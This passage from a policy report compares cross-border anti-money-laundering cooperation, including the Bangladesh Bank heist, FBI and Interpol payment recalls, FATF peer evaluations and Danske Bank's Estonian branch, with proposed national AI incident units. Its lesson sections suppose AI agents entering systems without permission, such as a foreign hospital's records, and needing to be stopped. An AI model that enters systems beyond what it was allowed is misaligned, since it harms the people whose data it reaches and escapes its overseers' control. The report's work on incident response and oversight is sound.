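There was also a more direct reason to distrust Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring. In *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, the columnist Ilze Znotina wrote that its requests for intelligence had been political and had targeted opponents. In *Egmont FIUs finally suspend Russia's puppet agency Rosfin from group*, Houlihan cites five people who had dealt with the unit and said it acted as an arm of the FSB, Russia's security service. Both pieces appeared in the same trade publication, and the group's statement doesn't mention misuse. If the allegations are right, other units may have helped Russia track its critics' money while believing they were fighting crime.

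The principles offer only partial protection against this. A government that wants to find an exile's bank account can accuse the exile of embezzlement, and the request will look much like any other. The receiving unit can ask for more facts about the case. It can also refuse to let the foreign unit pass the information to the police if that would be clearly disproportionate to the exile's interests, but by then the foreign unit already has the information. The principles contain no express ground for refusing a request because it is political. A unit that isn't independent is also the least likely to respect the limits on use, which is another reason the group makes independence a condition of membership.

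### Slow answers and unequal powers

Most failures are more ordinary problems of delay and poor information. The handbook draws on answers from 106 jurisdictions, whose officials described many of the same problems. Criminals can move money in seconds, while an exchange between countries can take days, weeks or months. Replies sometimes contain too little detail to act on, or raw material that nobody has analysed. With some requests, the reader has to work through a pile of documents to find the connection to the receiving country.

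Some units reply poorly because their powers are weak. When the unit in Madrid asks about an account, one unit can call the bank and obtain statements, a list of assets and the internet addresses the customer used. Another can approach the bank only if the bank has already filed a report in the same case. Otherwise, it can search only its own database and may reply that it found nothing. Madrid could easily mistake that reply for evidence that no account exists. The Egmont Group surveys its members' powers every two years, partly so that units know what they can usefully ask of one another.

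Reciprocity makes this inequality harder to deal with. It gives units a reason to share information, and it put useful pressure on Switzerland, which was withholding information it had. But a small unit with few staff and weak legal powers may be willing to help and still have little to offer. If better-equipped units answer its requests last, it will have even less information to help it catch criminals.

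Data protection law is another obstacle. Two countries may have incompatible rules on what data an agency can send abroad or how long it can keep the data, and the conflicts multiply as more countries join a case. FIU.net partly solves this problem. Each EU unit keeps its data on its own server, and the system can compare names in coded form, so two units can learn that they have a suspect in common without opening their files to each other. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for its own network.

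It is hard to tell whether exchange is improving. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* reported 22,538 exchanges between members in 2017, almost the same as the number of requests in 2024, although the network had grown. Exchanges and requests may not be comparable, and units may also have become more selective, as the handbook suggests. Message counts alone can't show whether exchange has improved, because a reply of "no information found" counts as much as one that leads to a flat in Canada.

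Even so, FIUs have an advantage over the police, because an FIU has one counterpart in each country and a secure way to reach it. A detective who needs help abroad may face dozens of forces with overlapping responsibilities and not know which one to call. The detective can instead ask the FIU at home to put the question to the FIU abroad, as long as the request makes clear who wants the information and why.

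### The lesson for AI incidents

If each country had an AI incident unit, warnings like OpenAI's to Australia would have an obvious recipient. The FIUs' experience suggests that these units should also agree in advance on what a request must contain, who may see the answer and when a unit may refuse. They could do this without a treaty, although some countries would have to change their own laws. Each unit would also need the power to obtain logs and other records from developers in its country, or it would often have to reply that it had found nothing. Limits on how units use the information they receive would matter at least as much as they do for bank records, because a warning about an AI incident may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

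## Can the system act within hours?

Most anti-money-laundering work is slow. A bank's report may sit for years before an investigator needs it, and FIUs give one another weeks to answer a request. But when a victim finds that a thief has just sent their money abroad, someone has to stop it before it moves again. The emergency recall of stolen payments is the financial system's closest equivalent to incident response, though it makes up only a small part of anti-money-laundering work. In fiscal year 2025, American firms filed millions of suspicious activity reports, while FinCEN counted 392 referrals to its emergency programme for stolen payments.

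### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and tried to steal $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent 35 payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft in a 2016 investigation for Reuters. The hackers seem to have chosen the date because banks would be closed. The weekend begins on Friday in Bangladesh and on Saturday in New York, and the following Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines, where most of the stolen money went.

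| New York | Dhaka | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 9.55 am | Thursday, 8.55 pm | The first false order arrives, and 34 more follow over the next four hours |
| Thursday, about 5 pm | Friday, about 4 am | The Fed has already paid five orders and asks Bangladesh Bank about 12 others |
| Thursday, 11.30 pm | Friday, 10.30 am | The duty official finds that the printer for SWIFT messages has stopped, assumes an ordinary fault and leaves 45 minutes later |
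| Friday | Friday night | The Fed reviews all the orders and sends two more queries, which do not get through |
| Saturday, 1.30 am | Saturday, 12.30 pm | Staff in Dhaka finally print the messages and discover the theft |
| Later on Saturday | Later on Saturday | Bangladesh Bank sends the Fed three emails and a fax, and telephones several times; nobody responds |
| Monday, about 1 am | Monday, about noon | Bangladesh Bank gets SWIFT working and asks the Fed to recall the money |
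| Monday evening | Tuesday morning | The Fed says it has alerted the banks that passed the money on |

The Fed had a chance to stop all 35 orders on Thursday, when it first rejected them because they did not name the next bank in the chain. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again, and five, totalling $101 million, went through automatically. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed fewer than two orders per working day over the previous eight months, none of them to an individual, but the Fed usually did not look for odd patterns until the day after payment. Luck played a large part in saving the other $850 million. Many of the orders included a Philippine bank branch's address containing the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions, and the match led the Fed's staff to look more closely.

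After that, both banks lost time because neither could reach the other. The hackers had sabotaged the system in Dhaka that received the Fed's questions. Bangladesh Bank had no emergency contact in New York, so it took an email address and telephone numbers from the Fed's website, all for weekday use. It discovered the theft within about 40 hours of the first order but needed two more days to get a message to someone who would read it.

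The money had meanwhile passed through three commercial banks in New York. The Daily Star's *Responses from NY banks were sluggish* describes an internal Bangladesh Bank document on how they answered its requests of 8 February to stop the payments. Wells Fargo replied the same day and identified the receiving bank. Bank of New York Mellon replied a day later that it could not find the transaction, and Citibank took a month. Bangladesh Bank was preparing a legal claim when it wrote the document, so the account is hardly neutral, but the three banks' responses differed greatly. A bank in Sri Lanka cooperated promptly in returning the $20 million sent there, which a spelling mistake had held up.

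The other $81 million reached Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila on 5 February. A Philippine senator told a hearing that RCBC let the account holders withdraw money despite a stop order dated 8 February, according to NTV Online's *Philippine bank allowed fund withdrawal ignoring NY Fed’s stop order* (2016). The article names the New York Fed as the sender, but the sender may have been Bangladesh Bank, which was asking other banks along the route to stop the payments that day. RCBC later dismissed the branch manager and deputy manager, whom it accused of breaking its rules and falsifying documents. A weekend hotline in New York would have got the order to Manila before the branch reopened after the holiday, but it could not have made the branch obey.

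By 2025, Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million. Its lawsuit against RCBC in New York Supreme Court has involved at least 57 motions, according to an order in the case, *Bangladesh Bank vs. Rizal Commercial Banking*. In Dhaka, the police investigators' report had been postponed for the hundredth time, bdnews24 (2026) reported, and was due in court again in November 2026. The Fed responded faster, setting up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders within months, according to a source who spoke to Das and Spicer.

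### The American kill chain

The FBI calls its procedure for stolen payments the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. A victim asks their bank to recall the payment and files a complaint on an FBI website. Software passes promising complaints to a small unit, the Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in 2018. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*.

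Payments abroad take more steps. Under the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, the team forwards the case to FinCEN and to the FBI's office for the country concerned. FinCEN then encourages the FIU there to stop the money and send it back, but cannot order it to, because the foreign unit acts under its own country's law. Victims cannot go to FinCEN themselves, since a law enforcement agency has to refer the case.

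The programme's eligibility rules used to be stricter. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a guide from the American title-insurance industry, lists three requirements: a loss of at least $50,000, a recall notice already sent through SWIFT, and a transfer no more than 72 hours old. FinCEN (2026) now gives no minimum amount and treats 72 hours as the period in which the programme is most likely to succeed. The programme has helped stop $1.8 billion since 2015, and victims have got back over $1 billion of that.

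A freeze can also protect a thief's later targets. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company and wired more than $1.3 million for a property to a thief's account. The team had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the city's bank, which recalled the payment, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

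The FBI reports that the kill chain froze 58% of the money at stake in 2025. That rate covers 3,900 incidents that met the team's thresholds. People reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre that year, and the $679 million that banks froze equals about 3% of that total. The kill chain works fairly well for a large bank transfer that the victim notices quickly, but most reported fraud is not handled through it.

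Frozen money does not always get back to victims, either. Of the $362.6 million in cases that reached FinCEN in fiscal year 2025, foreign partners froze half, and victims had received about a quarter by the end of the year. Victims may still receive more, because a bank can freeze an account in minutes, but rival claims to the money take much longer to settle.

### Interpol's stop-payment mechanism

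FinCEN's programme serves American victims. Other countries can use Interpol's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), launched in 2022. Police in the victim's country send a request through Interpol's network of 196 countries, and police in the country receiving the money try to have the payment blocked. I-GRIP covers cryptocurrency as well as ordinary money. Caribbean News Global reported that an earlier version, the Anti-Money Laundering Rapid Response Protocol, went through several months of pilot tests before investigators used it in a live operation.

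I-GRIP's best-known success began in July 2024, when a company in Singapore received an email from a misspelt version of a supplier's address. The email asked it to pay into a new account in Timor-Leste. The company sent $42.3 million on 19 July and learned four days later that the real supplier had received nothing. Singapore's police asked Timor-Leste for help through I-GRIP, and the two countries recovered more than $40 million, according to Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. The 72 hours had already passed when the company discovered the fraud, but that figure is a rule of thumb for how fast thieves usually move money, and these thieves were slower than usual.

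Interpol's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* describes a smaller case in which Korean and Emirati police recovered all $3.91 million that a steel company had sent to Dubai. Gulf Daily News reported that Singapore and Oman blocked a $6.6 million transfer in 2026.

Interpol publicises such cases but has published no overall success rate. One of its officers, speaking at a banking conference covered in Finextra's *Sibos*, could not give any statistics on I-GRIP's use. The large totals in Interpol's press releases do not measure I-GRIP's success rate. The $293 million in *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* came from an operation that lasted more than three months and included raids and account freezes unrelated to I-GRIP.

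| Mechanism | Who can start it | Time window | Latest sums | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, payments within the US | A victim or bank, by complaint to the FBI | As soon as possible | $507 million of $833 million (2025) | 61% |
| FBI, payments abroad | The same; the FBI then brings in FinCEN | Best within 72 hours | $172 million of about $331 million (2025) | 52% |
| FinCEN's Rapid Response Program | An American law enforcement agency | Best within 72 hours | $182 million of $363 million (fiscal year 2025) | 50% |
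| I-GRIP | Police in the victim's country | Four days in the Timor-Leste case | $6.6 million in one 2026 case; no total | Not published |

The second and third rows overlap, because the FBI's foreign cases go through FinCEN. The FBI doesn't publish the amount at stake in those cases, so the $331 million is its overall total minus its domestic total. The success rate is lower abroad, as one would expect with a longer chain of people, but the cases also differ in size. The average foreign case involved about $1 million, more than four times the domestic average.

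### The power to hold a payment

Even an accurate warning achieves little if nobody in the receiving country has the legal power to stop the payment. The FATF revised its recommendations in 2023 to address this. Countries must now enable their FIU or another authority to immediately suspend a suspicious transaction or withhold consent to it. The law must set a maximum length for the suspension, which should give officials enough time to examine the payment and, if necessary, seek a longer freeze.

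The change was needed because almost a third of the FIUs that answered the survey of their powers could not suspend a transaction themselves. They would have had to find a police officer, prosecutor or judge who could, though some of their countries may have had a quick way of doing so. The FATF's evaluators are only a year into the round that will test the new requirement, so it is too early to know how many countries can use the power at the weekend.

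FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group's *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-enabled Fraud* (2023) also urged countries to work together to intercept stolen money quickly, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *FATF/Interpol/Egmont Group* (2023). A 2026 FATF paper asked for stronger tools to freeze and reclaim the proceeds of fraud and for faster sharing between countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF warns of rising cyber-enabled fraud and widening money laundering*. FATF has said it will concentrate on fraud over the next few years.

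### Why some recalls succeed

Knowing whom to call helps a great deal. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried separately to reach the receiving bank, without success. The FBI's team then asked the same bank for a freeze and learned that the full amount was still there and on hold. The lawyers had the same facts as the FBI but lacked its contacts. For a theft across time zones, the contact also has to be on duty at night and on public holidays, as Bangladesh Bank found.

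The person who answers must be able to hold the money before anyone has proved a crime. A bank that freezes an honest customer's account may face a claim for damages, so the FBI advises victims to ask their own bank for a letter of indemnity, which promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall is mistaken. A time limit on the suspension protects the customer. Mistakes are a real danger, because the account holder in the Missouri case was also a fraud victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

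A request to FinCEN requires only the names and numbers of the two accounts, the two banks and their countries, the date, the amount and currency, and a summary of the fraud. FinCEN welcomes more, such as the thief's telephone details or cryptocurrency addresses, but the request can go ahead without them. The victim only wants the money to stay where it is, so the request needs far less information than a prosecutor's request for trial evidence would.

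### The lesson for AI incidents

An AI incident unit would need an emergency line separate from its ordinary exchange of intelligence, staffed at all hours, with a form short enough to complete during an attack. The form might ask which system an agent has entered, when, from which internet addresses or accounts, and whom to call back. The line has to reach someone who can stop the agent, most likely an engineer at the developer or cloud company, and there has to be a clear legal basis for pausing the agent before the cause is settled. The pause should expire unless someone justifies extending it, because the agent may be doing legitimate work for a paying customer. Even a very good emergency line may be too slow for some agents, but it could have shortened the day and a half that OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in an inbox.

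## What do peer evaluations measure, and can they be trusted?

The FATF's mutual evaluations try to judge both a country's laws and its results, and they rate the two separately. A country can meet the FATF's 2023 requirement on suspending suspicious payments by passing a law, but the law is of little use if nobody is on duty at weekends to apply it.

### Two sets of marks

The marks for laws, which the FATF calls technical compliance, cover each of the 40 recommendations. Assessors check whether the country has the statutes, regulations and agencies that each recommendation requires. The marks for results, which the FATF calls effectiveness, cover 11 "immediate outcomes". Among other things, assessors check whether officials understand the country's main laundering risks, whether they cooperate with other countries, and whether courts convict launderers and confiscate their money. Each scale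 has four grades, which the FATF (2022) explains in a review of 120 evaluations.

| Laws | Meaning | Results | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Outcome achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
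| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Achieved barely or not at all; fundamental improvements needed |

The FATF treats the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory.

The FATF's evaluation of Italy, published in April 2026, shows why one set of marks would not be enough. Italy received the top grade for the recommendation on sanctions. But according to the FATF's summary of the findings, *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), Italian supervisors take a long time to impose sanctions on firms and fail to publish them. Banks therefore have less reason to worry about fines than the statute suggests.

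### From the first submission to the vote

The country and the FATF's permanent staff, the secretariat, agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will debate the result. The steps come from procedures that the FATF published before the current round (FATF, 2022) and has since amended, most recently in June 2026, so some of the intervals may have changed.

| Time | What happens |
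|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | The FATF's president confirms the assessors; the country describes its risks and any changes to its laws; the secretariat asks other countries how well it cooperates |
| 6 months before | The assessors draft a note on the areas that need most attention |
| 5 months before | The assessors send the country a first analysis of its laws |
| 4 months before | The country sends its evidence of results |
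| 2 months before | The assessors send their initial findings; the country proposes a programme of meetings |
| The visit, usually 13 to 16 working days | The assessors meet officials and businesses, then agree on preliminary marks |
| 6 weeks after | The assessors send the country a first draft of the report |
| By about 19 weeks after | The country has commented on two drafts and three outside reviewers on one; the assessors and the country meet to settle disagreements |
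| At least 27 weeks after | The plenary debates the report |

The five or six assessors are mainly experts from other member countries, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. They can ask to meet bankers without a government official in the room, and the host has to take precautions against listening devices.

The host country also has to prove that its system works. It drafts the programme of meetings and supplies most of the evidence. The assessors can add meetings, ask for more documents and consult outside sources, but the country has a good deal of control over what they see first. The assessors never send the country a test request to measure how long it takes to answer.

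Comments from other countries are the best check on an evaluated country's account of itself. If Spain has waited two years for bank records from Italy, it can tell the assessors evaluating Italy. However, the secretariat shows all comments to the evaluated country and gives it a chance to respond. Spain will want Italy's help with its next case, and Italy may comment when Spain is evaluated, so Spain has some reason to soften its criticism.

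Before the plenary, a working group discusses the most important disputes, usually about five, and settles those it can. The plenary then debates the report for three or four hours and can change it only by consensus. Because one member can block a change, it is hard for a country to get a better mark by lobbying, but it is also hard to correct a mark that is too generous.

After an evaluation is published, a country with good marks reports occasionally on its progress, a country with worse marks reports more often, and the worst performers enter the review that can lead to the grey list.

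### Italy's mark for international cooperation

FATF assessors visited Italy in June and July 2025, and the plenary approved their report in February 2026, according to 9colonne's *Anti-money laundering, FATF recognises strength of Italy's system*. Italy was compliant with 18 recommendations, largely compliant with 18 and partially compliant with four. On results, it received "substantial" ratings for eight outcomes and "moderate" ratings for three, with no "high" or "low" ratings.

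Italy's clearest weakness was access to information about who really owns a company. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that the FATF criticised Italy for blocking access to its national ownership database, even for law enforcement.

Six of the marks concern cooperation with other countries.

| What the assessors marked | Italy's grade |
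|---|---|
| Joining the relevant international conventions | Compliant |
| Mutual legal assistance | Largely compliant |
| Mutual legal assistance to freeze and confiscate assets | Largely compliant |
| Extradition | Compliant |
| Other cooperation, including exchanges between FIUs | Largely compliant |
| Cooperation in practice | Substantial |

The FATF supports the last of these by citing more than 50 joint investigation teams with other European countries, 37 of which Italy initiated. It also cites the liaison officers that the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, posts around the world, and Italy's part in networks of asset-recovery specialists. The joint teams are good evidence that other countries trust Italian investigators, because each team needs a foreign partner willing to share a case. But the number of teams doesn't show what they achieved. Italy pursued and confiscated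 over €7 billion during the evaluation period, and the summary gives no figure for how much of that depended on help from abroad.

The mark also covers both extraditing a suspect, which can take years, and passing on an account number, which should take hours. A country could be excellent at one and poor at the other and still receive "substantial", so an investigator in Madrid who needs an answer from Rome on a Saturday learns little from the mark.

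The grade also doesn't distinguish Italy much from its peers. In the 2022 review, 86% of the FATF members that assessors had evaluated received ratings of "substantial" or "high" for cooperation.

### Good laws and weak results

The 2022 review covers every evaluation that the FATF and its regional bodies had published since 2013, and is unusually frank for an organisation's report on its own system. The FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% had satisfactory results. These figures appear to be averages across all the marks rather than counts of countries that passed everything. FATF members scored 85% for laws and 43% for results, compared with 73% and 14% for other countries.

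Just over half of countries had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were effective at making ownership transparent. Almost 90% had given their supervisors adequate legal powers, but only 10% supervised effectively. Banks generally understood their risks better than estate agents, lawyers and accountants did.

Part of the gap between laws and results comes from the way the FATF compiled the figures. A country that fixes its law after an evaluation can apply for a better mark, and the review used these updated marks where it could. It took the marks for results from the original evaluations, some of them many years old, so they don't reflect any improvement since. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of countries with a satisfactory mark rose from 51% at the first evaluation to 75% after the updates. Even if updates had raised the marks for every recommendation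 by as much, more than half of the overall gap would remain.

Cooperation is among the outcomes with the best marks in the review, and half of all countries were rated satisfactory on it. Yet investigations of complex cross-border laundering remained rare, and authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. The FATF concluded that the current level of cooperation was not leading to successful investigations and recoveries.

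One possible explanation is that the marks are too generous. Officials often keep no record of informal exchanges, so assessors have little to count and may give the country the benefit of the doubt. Another is that countries answer requests well but seldom make them, so they look helpful to foreign colleagues but fail to pursue their own cases abroad. In a sample of 59 reports, assessors viewed the legal assistance that countries provided positively in 61% of cases, but the assistance they sought in only 34%. This supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

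### Laws passed for the visit

Assessors count only laws that are in force by the end of their visit, so even a good bill earns no credit while it is still before parliament. The rule is fair, but it gives every government a deadline, and many seem to time their legislation to meet it.

The clearest evidence concerns national risk assessments, in which governments identify their money-laundering problems. In the sample of 59 reports, nearly two-thirds of countries had finished their assessments in the year before the visit, and about a third of those had finished less than six months before it. For more than half of the countries, the assessment was their first. The FATF notes that governments therefore often had no time to act on the findings before the assessors arrived. It also says many countries still take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws.

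The work may have been genuine despite its timing. A risk assessment written for foreign evaluators can still be useful after they leave, and some of these countries might never have produced one without the visit. But a law passed in a hurry may have no budget, no trained staff and no official who thinks it is needed.

Separate marks for results are a reasonable defence against this. A country can pass a law a month before assessors visit, but it can't produce five years of convictions in that time. However, marking results can tempt police to pursue easy cases. A police force that needs convictions can get them fastest by charging people who carry small amounts of drug money, rather than a lawyer who launders a minister's money by buying villas. The FATF recognised this problem in *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). Assessors in the current round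 must pay more attention to whether a country is tackling its major risks, and not only lower-risk areas where investigations and convictions are easier.

### Can assessors tell what works?

Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) carried out the most detailed outside examination of the evaluations, published as *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*. The IMF, which conducts some of the evaluations, gave them access to staff and documents but did not fund the work. They looked closely at four IMF assessments, interviewed people at the IMF and the FATF, and visited Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius.

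Halliday and colleagues studied the round that ran from 2003 to 2012, when assessors looked almost entirely at whether countries had adopted the rules and appeared to apply them. The FATF had not defined its objectives precisely enough to evaluate progress towards them reliably. Nor had it shown that countries that followed its standards were more likely to reach those objectives, relying instead on the plausibility of that link. They also found that a large proportion of assessors had conducted only one evaluation, so many countries were marked by people who had no other country to compare them with.

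The study came out just as the FATF began to mark results. Halliday and colleagues welcomed the change but warned that most countries lacked the data to support such marks and were unlikely to have it in the foreseeable future. Italy's marks come from a later and better method, so the study's findings don't show that they are wrong. But the missing data is still a problem. Eight years later, the FATF was still urging countries to improve their data on financial crime and to record how often they cooperated.

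Some of the missing information may be impossible to collect. Suppose two countries each convict 100 launderers a year, but 200 people launder money in one and 10,000 in the other. The first country convicts half of its launderers and the second only 1%, but assessors see 100 convictions in both because nobody knows how many launderers went uncaught. Similarly, an increase in suspicious transaction reports could mean that banks have become more vigilant, that crime has risen, or that banks have started reporting everything to avoid a fine.

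Assessors can partly get around this by comparing a country's cases with its risks. If a government says corruption is its main problem but prosecutes only drug couriers, something is wrong, even if nobody knows the true amount of corruption. The test is sensible, but it depends on an honest list of risks, and the government writes the first version of that list.

Without a reliable measure of laundering, researchers also struggle to test whether good marks predict anything. Halliday and colleagues give three discouraging examples. Countries with high corruption and huge illicit flows received marks on the core recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. Several of the world's largest banks repeatedly broke the rules in countries whose systems looked among the most effective. Cyprus's evaluations did not show the size of its problem with illegal money, which had apparently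 been an open secret for years. The evidence on Cyprus is a confidential document, so outsiders can't check it.

These are cases where evaluations missed something, so they don't show how often bad marks were accurate warnings. They also come from the older round, when assessors mostly marked countries on their laws. A corrupt country with well-written laws deserved good marks in that round, but people were wrong to read those marks as a measure of how much dirty money it handled.

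The marks for laws therefore deserve more trust than the marks for results. A mark for laws is fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare the statute with the recommendation. A mark for results is the informed opinion of half a dozen experts after about ten days of meetings. They can probably identify a country where almost nothing works, but their judgement is less convincing when they have to choose between "moderate" and "substantial". For some countries, that choice helps determine how closely the FATF monitors them afterwards.

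### What the FATF has changed

In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (April 2022), FATF ministers acknowledged "with concern" that not all countries had effective measures. They promised to fix the significant gaps in their own laws during the next round of evaluations.

That round formally began in 2024, and its six-year cycle replaces rounds that took ten years on average. FATF's *Italy* page, for example, lists evaluations published in 2006, 2016 and 2026, so a minister could take office after one evaluation and retire before the next. Assessors now also generally carry over a country's earlier mark if neither its law nor the relevant standard has changed, which leaves more time to examine results.

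Each country now receives a short list of key recommended actions, normally no more than two or three for each outcome that needs major improvement. The FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister, who might not read the full report of a few hundred pages. Italy's list includes improving access to ownership information and making sure lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses understand their risks better.

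If a country has not completed the list within three years, the FATF automatically applies a range of measures, which can include raising its concerns in public. Under the earlier system, a country could improve its marks by amending its laws without changing how its police and supervisors worked. The new list can include practical changes as well as legal ones, so amending laws alone should no longer be enough. No country has yet reached the deadline in the round of reports that includes Italy's, and the threat of these measures will have little effect if the FATF is lenient when one does.

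The FATF has also tried to secure enough good assessors. Assessors must pass a training course, and reviewers from other countries check each draft for consistency, although these reviewers cannot change the ratings. Under a later version of the procedures, the FATF will charge members that haven't supplied their share of experts by June 2031. However, the rules ask for only one assessor with previous experience, and only "to the extent possible", so they still allow a team of beginners and do little to answer Halliday and colleagues' complaint.

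A faster cycle needs more assessors and takes more time from the officials under evaluation. The trade publication AML Intelligence points out that in countries with small administrations, the people who write progress reports for the FATF are often the same people who are supposed to make the changes. Such a country may have four officials who understand money laundering, and if all four spend the spring writing reports, they will make less progress on the changes themselves.

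### The lesson for AI incidents

Reviewers of a country's AI incident response should read its laws and also test what happens when an alert arrives. They could tell the country to expect a test during the year without giving the date. Then, at 3 am on a Sunday, they could send its AI incident unit a short message, marked as an exercise, about an imaginary agent that has entered a foreign hospital's records, and time how long the unit takes to reach someone at the developer who could stop the agent. This would produce a measurable result and take much less of a small country's time than months of written submissions. It would not show whether the government would pass on a warning that embarrassed one of its own companies, so reviewers should also ask its foreign counterparts, in confidence, how it had handled real cases. OpenAI's warning went to an Australian inbox that staff checked once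 a day, and a test message could have revealed the problem before the real warning arrived.

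## Why did the Danske Bank case go unstopped for years?

Denmark and Estonia both had financial intelligence units (FIUs), laws against money laundering, and bank supervisors who wrote to each other. Yet from 2007 to 2015, customers from outside Estonia moved about €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. That is roughly ten times what Estonia's economy then produced in a year.

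The figure comes from the bank's own inquiry, the law firm Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018). The firm expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but had no accurate estimate. It had examined the 6,200 customers with the most warning signs, out of 15,000, and found nearly all of them suspicious. Bruun & Hjejle also advises Danske on other matters and doesn't call its inquiry impartial. However, much of its account matches the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2022.

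### Two supervisors for one branch

Danske acquired its Estonian business when it bought a Finnish bank in 2007, and turned the business into a branch in 2008. A foreign branch has a home supervisor in the country where the bank is headquartered and a host supervisor in the country where the branch operates. Under EU rules, the host supervisor, Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon, checked the branch's defences against money laundering. The home supervisor, the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority (Danish FSA), checked the bank's capital and how headquarters ran the whole group.

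The split makes sense because officials in Tallinn know the local market and can read the files. But headquarters decided who ran the branch and how much to spend on its controls. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because it would cost too much. As a result, headquarters could not monitor the payments directly, and many of the customer files were in Estonian or Russian.

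Danish inspectors visited the branch in 2009 and 2011 to check whether borrowers would repay their loans, according to the Danish FSA (2019). These inspections were unlikely to pick up the foreign customers, who mostly moved money and borrowed very little. Yet those customers brought in 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses in 2013.

### The warnings

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did | Who was misled or left out |
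|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | The Russian central bank reports suspicious payments | Danish FSA, then Danske's executives | Danske denies a problem; the Danish FSA passes the denial to Estonia | Danish FSA, misled about the Estonian inspection |
| 2007 | Estonian inspectors find that the branch knows too little about foreign customers | The branch and headquarters; the Danish FSA gets the conclusions | The branch closes 597 accounts; a 2009 inspection finds improvement and some gaps | Danish FSA, as above |
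| 2012 and 2013 | Finantsinspektsioon raises the number of high-risk customers, then a Russian list of suspect ones | Danish FSA | It questions Danske and relays the answers; in 2013 it offers a joint inspection | Both supervisors, misled about the controls |
| Mid-2013 | A correspondent bank stops handling the branch's dollar payments | A member of Danske's executive board | Danske reviews the business; another bank takes over the payments | American banks, misled about the controls |
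| December 2013 | A whistleblower reports false accounts and complicit staff | An executive board member and managers in three departments | Auditors confirm much of it; Danske ends some business but keeps most customers | Danish FSA, not told by the bank until January 2015; the board of directors, which never saw the emails |
| 2014 | Estonian inspectors find that monitoring does not work | The branch and headquarters | The branch rejects most of the findings | The board of directors, which never received the report |
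| July 2015 | The bank handling most of the branch's dollars withdraws | Headquarters | Danske speeds up the closure of the business | The board of directors |

### How the branch vouched for itself

The Russian central bank described payments for goods that never crossed a border. It put them at "billions of rubles monthly", when a billion roubles was worth nearly €30 million. Danske replied to the Danish FSA that Estonian inspectors had recently made no "material observations". The inspectors had found the branch's written rules mostly adequate but its practice deficient, and Bruun & Hjejle comment that the opposite of Danske's statement would have been more correct.

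The Danish FSA could have caught this, because it received the inspectors' conclusions around the same time. Instead, it was somewhat reassured that Estonia was already looking into the area, and told Finantsinspektsioon that Danske saw no problem.

People inside the bank answered warning signs with reassurances. In March 2010 an executive raised a concern about the many Russian transfers. According to the minutes, a colleague replied that the Russian central bank had been contacted and had agreed to them. The board also discussed why the branch had a 30% share of suspicious activity reports, and was told that Danske's standards were higher than those of other Estonian banks.

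In 2012 Finantsinspektsioon told the Danish FSA that the concentration of risky customers was "not accidental". The Danish FSA questioned Danske, found its first answer inadequate and asked for more information. Danske's compliance department sent a detailed description of the controls, based on what the branch had told it. The US Department of Justice found that the head of compliance had done nothing to verify the branch's claims. The Danish FSA reviewed the procedures on paper and reached a preliminary view that they were satisfactory.

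Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian supervisor, wrote again in 2013, and Danske answered the Danish FSA within a day by sending the previous year's letter. The branch then met Finantsinspektsioon and wrote the minutes, which mostly recorded the branch's own statements. Finantsinspektsioon added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average. Danske forwarded the minutes to the Danish FSA as further reassurance.

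By then the Danish FSA had a letter from headquarters, a description of the controls, references to favourable internal audits and the branch's minutes of its meeting with the host supervisor. All four depended heavily on the branch, although they looked like separate reasons for confidence. The branch's own employees had carried out almost all of the audit work.

The Danish FSA rejects the criticism that it was too trusting, pointing out that it asked follow-up questions and compared the answers with Estonia's findings. These steps show that it did act, but it mostly asked for better descriptions of the controls. It would have learned more from a sample of customer files, as Danske's own auditors did in 2014.

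### What the bank did with the whistleblower's report

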